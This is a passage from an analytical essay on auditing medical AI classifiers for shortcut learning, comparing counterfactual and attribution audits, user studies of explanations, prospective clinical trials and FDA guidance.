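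Finding that a classifier depends on a feature does not reveal where that dependence came from. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, the dermatologist who was joint senior author with Lee, suggested that a classifier might associate hair with melanoma because many melanomas in its training set happened to be on hairy skin. She said that exposing such a problem gives developers a chance to correct it. The correction would have to come from them, because the apps' training data is unpublished and outsiders cannot check it for hairy melanomas.

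### Colour, lighting and skin tone

The generators may change several things at once, so the team altered one attribute alone to measure its effect. They chose colour because a computer can shift it precisely. They recoloured all 20,260 images in their dermoscopic collection and ran each classifier on them. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions toward benign, lowering its average output by up to 0.17, and shifted Scanoma's toward malignant. These shifts were consistent with the dermatologists' notes.

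A change of 0.17 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. With a decision threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.60 to 0.43 would change the classification from malignant to benign. The recolouring closely resembles the white balancing that digital cameras do automatically, so the model could in principle classify the same mole differently in photos from two phones.

This is good evidence for premise 2, but only for colour. The team had no reliable way to add or remove most of the other attributes, such as a pigment network, without changing the rest of the image. For those, the evidence is that the generator changed them and the dermatologists noticed the changes.

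The most troubling attribute was darker surrounding skin. It was the second most common difference in the photographs, and it consistently pushed predictions towards "malignant", most prominently for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. If the classifiers respond to skin tone itself, people with darker skin may get more false alarms. But the generators also darkened areas in shadow and the rim of the lesion, and a dim room or a camera setting can darken a whole image, so the classifiers may be responding to something other than skin tone.

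The preprint said that the method had uncovered bias against darker skin, but also that it could not separate skin tone from lighting. The version in DeGrave's thesis is more careful. It describes an attempt to separate the two by changing the brightness of the photographs in three ways, which led to considerably different conclusions. Lighting could itself cause bias, because camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin. Still, the audit's image pairs do not measure errors, so they cannot establish bias. Another study had already found that dermatology models perform worse on darker skin, and the audit adds possible reasons.

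### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Critics of explanation methods worry that auditors may recognise a shortcut only if they have already thought of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class. In one case, all the hand X-rays of children before puberty carried the tag. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted feature to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

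When the tag was in the image, attribution maps highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for models that did not use it. The highlighted letters in the COVID-19 study would therefore have proved little without the text swap. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone looking for it.

The harder test used images without the planted feature, as when an auditor happens to have no tagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound models on these images and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. Their numbers are less decisive. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity between the two sets of hand X-ray maps was 0.35 to 0.39, where identical images score 1. By their own rule of thumb, this is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. However, an auditor who has only one model cannot make this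 comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. Without an explanation, the median rating of a faulty model was 4. Among people who weren't warned, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered it to 3, so they doubted the model but hardly rejected it. Among those who were warned, the only kind that lowered it to 2 was the one that measured the model's reliance on concepts someone had named beforehand.

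Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that existing ways of evaluating explanations have serious weaknesses and that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about the skin-cancer audit, because its participants judged dogs and saw no counterfactual images.

DeGrave and colleagues did not tell the generators which attributes to change or give the dermatologists a list of attributes to look for. A generator can also add a feature to an image that lacks it, which should help because attribution handles missing features worst. It can learn to add a feature only if that feature appears in enough of its training images.

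The argument is reasonable, but the team tested only half of it. They trained a classifier on images with no red dot, so that it had no reason to use one. Then they put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The older version of their technique changed the dot, which would have misled an auditor into thinking the classifier relied on it. The improved version did not change the dot, which shows that the method can avoid one kind of false alarm. They report no test of the opposite case, in which the classifier does use a planted shortcut and the dermatologists do not know about it. Adebayo and colleagues had already published a way to make such a classifier, so the test would not be hard to set up.

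The audit probably missed some of the features that the classifiers use. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may use patterns that people cannot see or describe. For example, models can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors struggle to do. The audit also reveals little about features that are rare in the images, such as sutures or patches. The thesis adds that the generators may seldom change the size of a lesion, even if the classifier relies on size, and that the method does not show how attributes work in combination.

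Other researchers had found a real shortcut of the rare kind with a much simpler method, which required them to suspect the shortcut in advance. They compared a skin-cancer system's outputs before and after marking patients' skin with the violet ink that surgeons use, and found that the ink affected the result.

### Searching without a dermatologist's eye

Lee's group next tried to automate the labelling. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature*, introduced MONET, a model trained on 105,550 skin images paired with text from medical publications. Given an image and a concept such as "ulcer", MONET scores how strongly the image shows it. An auditor can use these scores to check thousands of images for concepts that are more common in the ones a classifier gets wrong. This saves the dermatologists'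 time but weakens the reply to Adebayo and colleagues, because someone has to name the concepts.

Another approach is to examine the data before training a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), three of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, do this in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. They rate each recorded attribute on utility, which is how much it reveals about the diagnosis, and detectability, which is how well a computer can infer it from the image. An attribute can be a dangerous shortcut only if it scores high on both.

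They applied this method to the ISIC 2019 collection, from which Lee's group had also taken its dermoscopic images. The year of the image and its original height and width carried the highest risk. The year scored 0.052 for utility and 0.862 for detectability, while the patient's age scored 0.035 and 0.112. Year and size probably stand in for the clinic or the camera, and a computer could still infer them after the researchers resized every image. They estimated that a model relying on such a shortcut could lose about 0.2 in AUC in the worst case. A dermatologist comparing two pictures of a mole would not list the year as a difference, so this method can find shortcuts that the counterfactual audit would miss. But it shows only that a shortcut is available in the data, and it can consider only attributes that someone recorded.

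*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) returns to attribution but doesn't rely on a person to interpret the results. Its method, OSCAR, compares three models: the one under audit, one trained to predict a patient characteristic such as sex, and one trained for the original diagnosis on balanced data. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each model. It then measures how closely the audited model's ranking matches the sex model's, after controlling for the balanced model's ranking. A correlation near 1 suggests that the audited model uses the same parts of the image as a model trained to predict sex.

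In one experiment, researchers trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays in which almost all the women had the condition and almost all the men did not. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and on how they divided the images. It fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. OSCAR can therefore detect a cue that no radiologist could point to. Saliency maps read by eye and free-text reviews are unlikely to reveal such a cue.

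OSCAR would be difficult to use on moles because it assumes that the same region of every image shows roughly the same part of the body. That holds for chest X-rays, but a mole can be anywhere on the skin and at any angle to the camera. OSCAR also needs a label for the suspected characteristic. All of these methods could miss a shortcut that nobody recorded and no dermatologist can see.

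## Audits compared with prospective clinical validation

Even a careful audit can miss a shortcut, so a hospital might do better to skip the explanations and test whether the model works on patients. Prospective clinical validation tests a model on new patients as they arrive, in a study planned beforehand. In its strongest form, a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients or wards get the model's help and compare how the patients fare. An external test is cheaper because it uses existing data, but it measures only the accuracy of the model's outputs.

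According to Premise 4, an audit prevents failures that accuracy tests would miss or leave unexplained. Supporters of trials can accept this and still ask why anyone needs an explanation once a trial has shown that a model helps patients.

### The case for testing on patients

Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work. Some critics of explainable AI see no reason to hold software to a stricter standard. They argue that having an effective treatment matters more than understanding it, and that demanding explanations could even harm patients if it led developers to choose a simpler, less accurate model. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument before replying to it.

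Suchi Saria, who works on the early detection of sepsis at Johns Hopkins University, advocates prospective validation. She has a commercial interest in the subject as founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company. In a 2026 NEJM AI podcast episode, *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, she says that strong results on past records are only a starting point. In her view, whether a model reaches patients depends on prospective validation, how it fits into clinical work, whether physicians adopt it, who monitors it and who pays for it. Most of these factors concern the hospital, so an audit of the model would reveal little about them.

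The best-known criticism of the explanations themselves is "The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care", a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam. According to Cinà and colleagues, the article concludes that explanations can be useful for understanding a model in general, but not for making decisions about an individual patient. A doctor often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, and falls back on intuition. This criticism doesn't rule out the audits Lee wants, which use explanations to understand a model in general.

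Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mainly affects images. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor may assume the model recognised a kidney, when it may have used something else in the same pixels. A body mass index or glucose level in a patient's record has a plain meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a good reason for the prediction. By this reasoning, Prescience's explanations are easier to defend than a heat map of a mole.

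According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that explanations produced after the fact give people a false impression of understanding a black box, which they called "ersatz understanding". An auditor can have this impression as easily as a doctor, and an audit that stops at saliency maps does not guard against it. The best protection is to treat an explanation as a guess and test it, as Lee's group did by swapping the text between X-rays.

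### Explanations for doctors

A doctor reading an explanation has one patient and usually little time, while an auditor has thousands of cases and can experiment on the model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a survey of arguments on both sides, quotes an opponent of explanation who argues that a technical explanation may help manufacturers and auditors while giving a medical professional almost no insight.

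Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations for individual diagnoses in two experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the experiments in August 2026. The coauthors include Ghassemi, now at MIT, and Roxana Daneshjou, who led the skin-cancer audit with Lee.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged twelve photographs, both with and without an AI model's help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some were randomly assigned to also see a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early language model that can process images.

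The model's help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect depended heavily on whether the model was right:

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right (percentage points) | Change when it was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

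People who read a written explanation followed the model more, whether it was right or wrong. They still gained overall because the model was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a worse model, the written explanation would do more harm than the prediction alone once the model's accuracy fell below about 58%. Someone would have to measure the model's accuracy first, because the explanations did not help people recognise its mistakes.

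In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points for doctors who saw the prediction alone and 17.7 points for those who also read a written explanation. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, reported that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The averages follow that order, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations made doctors less accurate, but it gives no sign that they improved accuracy either.

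Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and they found that medical students relied more on the model in the same task. The task's difficulty may also have contributed, because doctors who get about one diagnosis in nine right on their own have few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. The doctors also ignored much of the model's correct advice. It was right about four-fifths of the time, but their first answers with its help were right only about a third of the time.

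Showing participants the model's answer before they gave their own also tended to increase the share who were right only when the model was right. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among doctors who read written explanations. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

This design separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction, which the Prescience experiment could not do. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends such comparisons, in which everyone gets the same predictions but only some people see explanations. But nobody in the MIT study examined a whole model or decided whether a hospital should use it, so the results are not evidence against audits. They are more relevant to the Lee group's hope that clinicians will be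 able to explain to patients how a model works. Chanwoo Kim told UW News that clinicians should know basic explainable AI techniques for this purpose. Soham Gadgil warned in the same interview that a chatbot's explanation of its own answer may sound plausible but be wrong, which fits what happened to the untrained participants.

### A shortcut that passes the external test

An invented example shows what an audit and a trial can each find. A model meant to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays instead flags every patient X-rayed on a portable scanner and nobody else. Staff take the portable scanner to patients too ill to go to the X-ray room. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have pneumonia. Staff use the portable scanner for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 without pneumonia. A second hospital uses portable scanners in the same way and has the same numbers. Later, both hospitals buy more portable scanners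 and use them for most patients.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia whom the model flags (out of 100) | 80 | 95 |
| Patients without pneumonia whom it flags (out of 900) | 90 | 630 |
| Share of flagged patients who have pneumonia | 47% | 13% |

The model passes an external test at the second hospital because its shortcut works there too. After the change, it wrongly flags seven in ten patients without pneumonia. It also misses fewer pneumonia cases, so a hospital that counted only missed cases would conclude the model had improved.

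A trial before the change would find the same 80 correct flags and 90 false ones without revealing the reason for them. The model might still fail the trial. Staff sent for the portable scanner because they already knew that the patient was very ill, so the flag would add little to what they knew, and patients might do no better with it. If the flag did speed up treatment, the model would pass, but the benefit would last only as long as the hospital's scanning habits stayed the same.

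An audit could expose the shortcut before the change. If the hospital records the scanner type, an auditor can sort the results by scanner and see that the model flagged all 170 patients with portable X-rays and none of the other 830. The auditor has to think of sorting by scanner but doesn't need an explanation method. Without that record, the auditor has to find the pattern in the images. A saliency map may not help, because a different scanner can change how the whole image looks. Counterfactual images are more likely to help, since the flagged versions of an X-ray should look more like portable ones.

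Monitoring would also catch the problem, but only after the change had affected patients. Flags would rise from 170 to 725 per thousand patients, and the hospital could notice this without waiting for confirmed diagnoses.

There is some evidence that real shortcuts carry over between hospitals in this way. In the 2020 preprint of their COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues reported that their models relied on the patient's position, and that position differed between positive and negative images consistently across the two collections. This shortcut could therefore raise a model's score on the external test too. They also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. These networks worked well on outside images, so a COVID-19 model could use either feature as a shortcut in a new hospital.

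DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, but their measurements do not establish this. About half of the performance disappeared on the external test, and they did not measure how much of the rest depended on shortcuts. Showing that a network can detect a patient's sex does not show that the COVID-19 models used it.

This is the best evidence from Lee's group for premise 4, that an accuracy test can miss a fault. But in the COVID-19 study, the external test had already revealed the failure. In the skin-cancer audit too, before examining any counterfactual images, DeGrave and colleagues tested the five classifiers on a collection that none of them had been trained on, and none performed satisfactorily. In both studies, the explanations mainly showed why the models failed.

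An audit also can't show whether a sound model helps anyone. Suppose auditors find that a pneumonia model relies only on signs of disease in the lungs. Its warnings may still reach doctors after treatment has begun, or staff may have learned to ignore them after too many false alarms. Only a prospective study can measure whether clinicians act on the output and whether their patients benefit.

### What Lee's group asks for

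Lundberg, Lee and colleagues called Prescience an initial attempt and said it needed prospective trials during live operations. DeGrave, Lee and colleagues offered the skin-cancer audit as a way for developers to find faults before paying for slower, more expensive tests at several sites. They also urged regulators to check whether the test data match the patients for whom a product is intended, and whether its accuracy varies with the camera, the lighting or the patient's skin tone. A regulator can make these checks without an explanation method, although an audit may help it decide which differences to look for.

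In 2025, Gadgil told UW News that AI systems should be tested as rigorously as new drugs and medical devices. He added that many developers have little incentive to be transparent, because a good score on a public benchmark is often enough for people to adopt a model. His comparison fits drugs better than devices, because US regulators clear many devices as substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial.

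In the 2020 preprint, which Lee co-wrote, DeGrave and colleagues made the group's strongest claim, that "explainable AI should be seen as a prerequisite to clinical deployment" of machine-learning models in healthcare. They also called for external validation, and a prerequisite need not be sufficient, so the claim is compatible with a demand for trials. The remaining disagreement is about a model that has passed a good trial but has never been audited. Critics who compare models to drugs would let a hospital use such a model, which the preprint's rule would prohibit.

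The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. Cinà and colleagues point out that medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, for example, because someone has to control the ways it can fail. The portable scanner suggests another reason the comparison is weak. New equipment can change the hospital data a model uses, but it doesn't change the body a drug acts on. A model's trial result can therefore go out of date quickly, and an audit can help the hospital identify which changes to watch for. This seems to be the best reason to audit a model that has already passed a trial.

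Cinà and colleagues also see a use for explanations before a trial. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat. Developers could save money by first using explanations to identify and discard clinically implausible models. Explanations could also help researchers decide which characteristics, such as the type of scanner in the example above, to balance between trial groups.

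Such screening saves money only if it rejects the right models. When features are as debatable as those in the skin-cancer audit, a strict reviewer might reject a good model before anyone had tried it. A compulsory audit would need a standard for passing, and neither the COVID-19 preprint nor the skin-cancer preprint proposes one.

Neither study reports that an audit led a company to change a product in use or improved any patient's outcome. Hospitals had probably made little or no clinical use of the COVID-19 models, so there may have been no patients to protect. The skin-cancer preprint describes what developers and regulators could do with its findings but does not report that any did.

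### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI that counts as a medical device. Much of its advice to developers comes as guidance, which is not legally binding. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their use. The agency later put the final version on the "B-list" of lower-priority documents in its agenda. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

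Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, a law firm's summary of the guidance, says developers are expected to be open about a model's architecture, test it on representative groups of patients, address bias early, and monitor the model after release for problems such as drift, a change in its performance over time. None of these steps requires a developer to find out which features the finished model relies on. A description of the architecture would not have revealed that the COVID-19 models used printed text. Monitoring for drift comes closest to addressing the portable scanner problem, but only once the model is in use.

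FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on planned updates. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it intends to change a model and test the changes. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance covers changes to the model, but in the scanner example only the hospital changes.

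In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper imposes no requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device manufacturers among other businesses, responded with *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Both criteria concern how people use a device, so by themselves they would give the same rating to a model that relies on the scanner and one that relies on the lungs.
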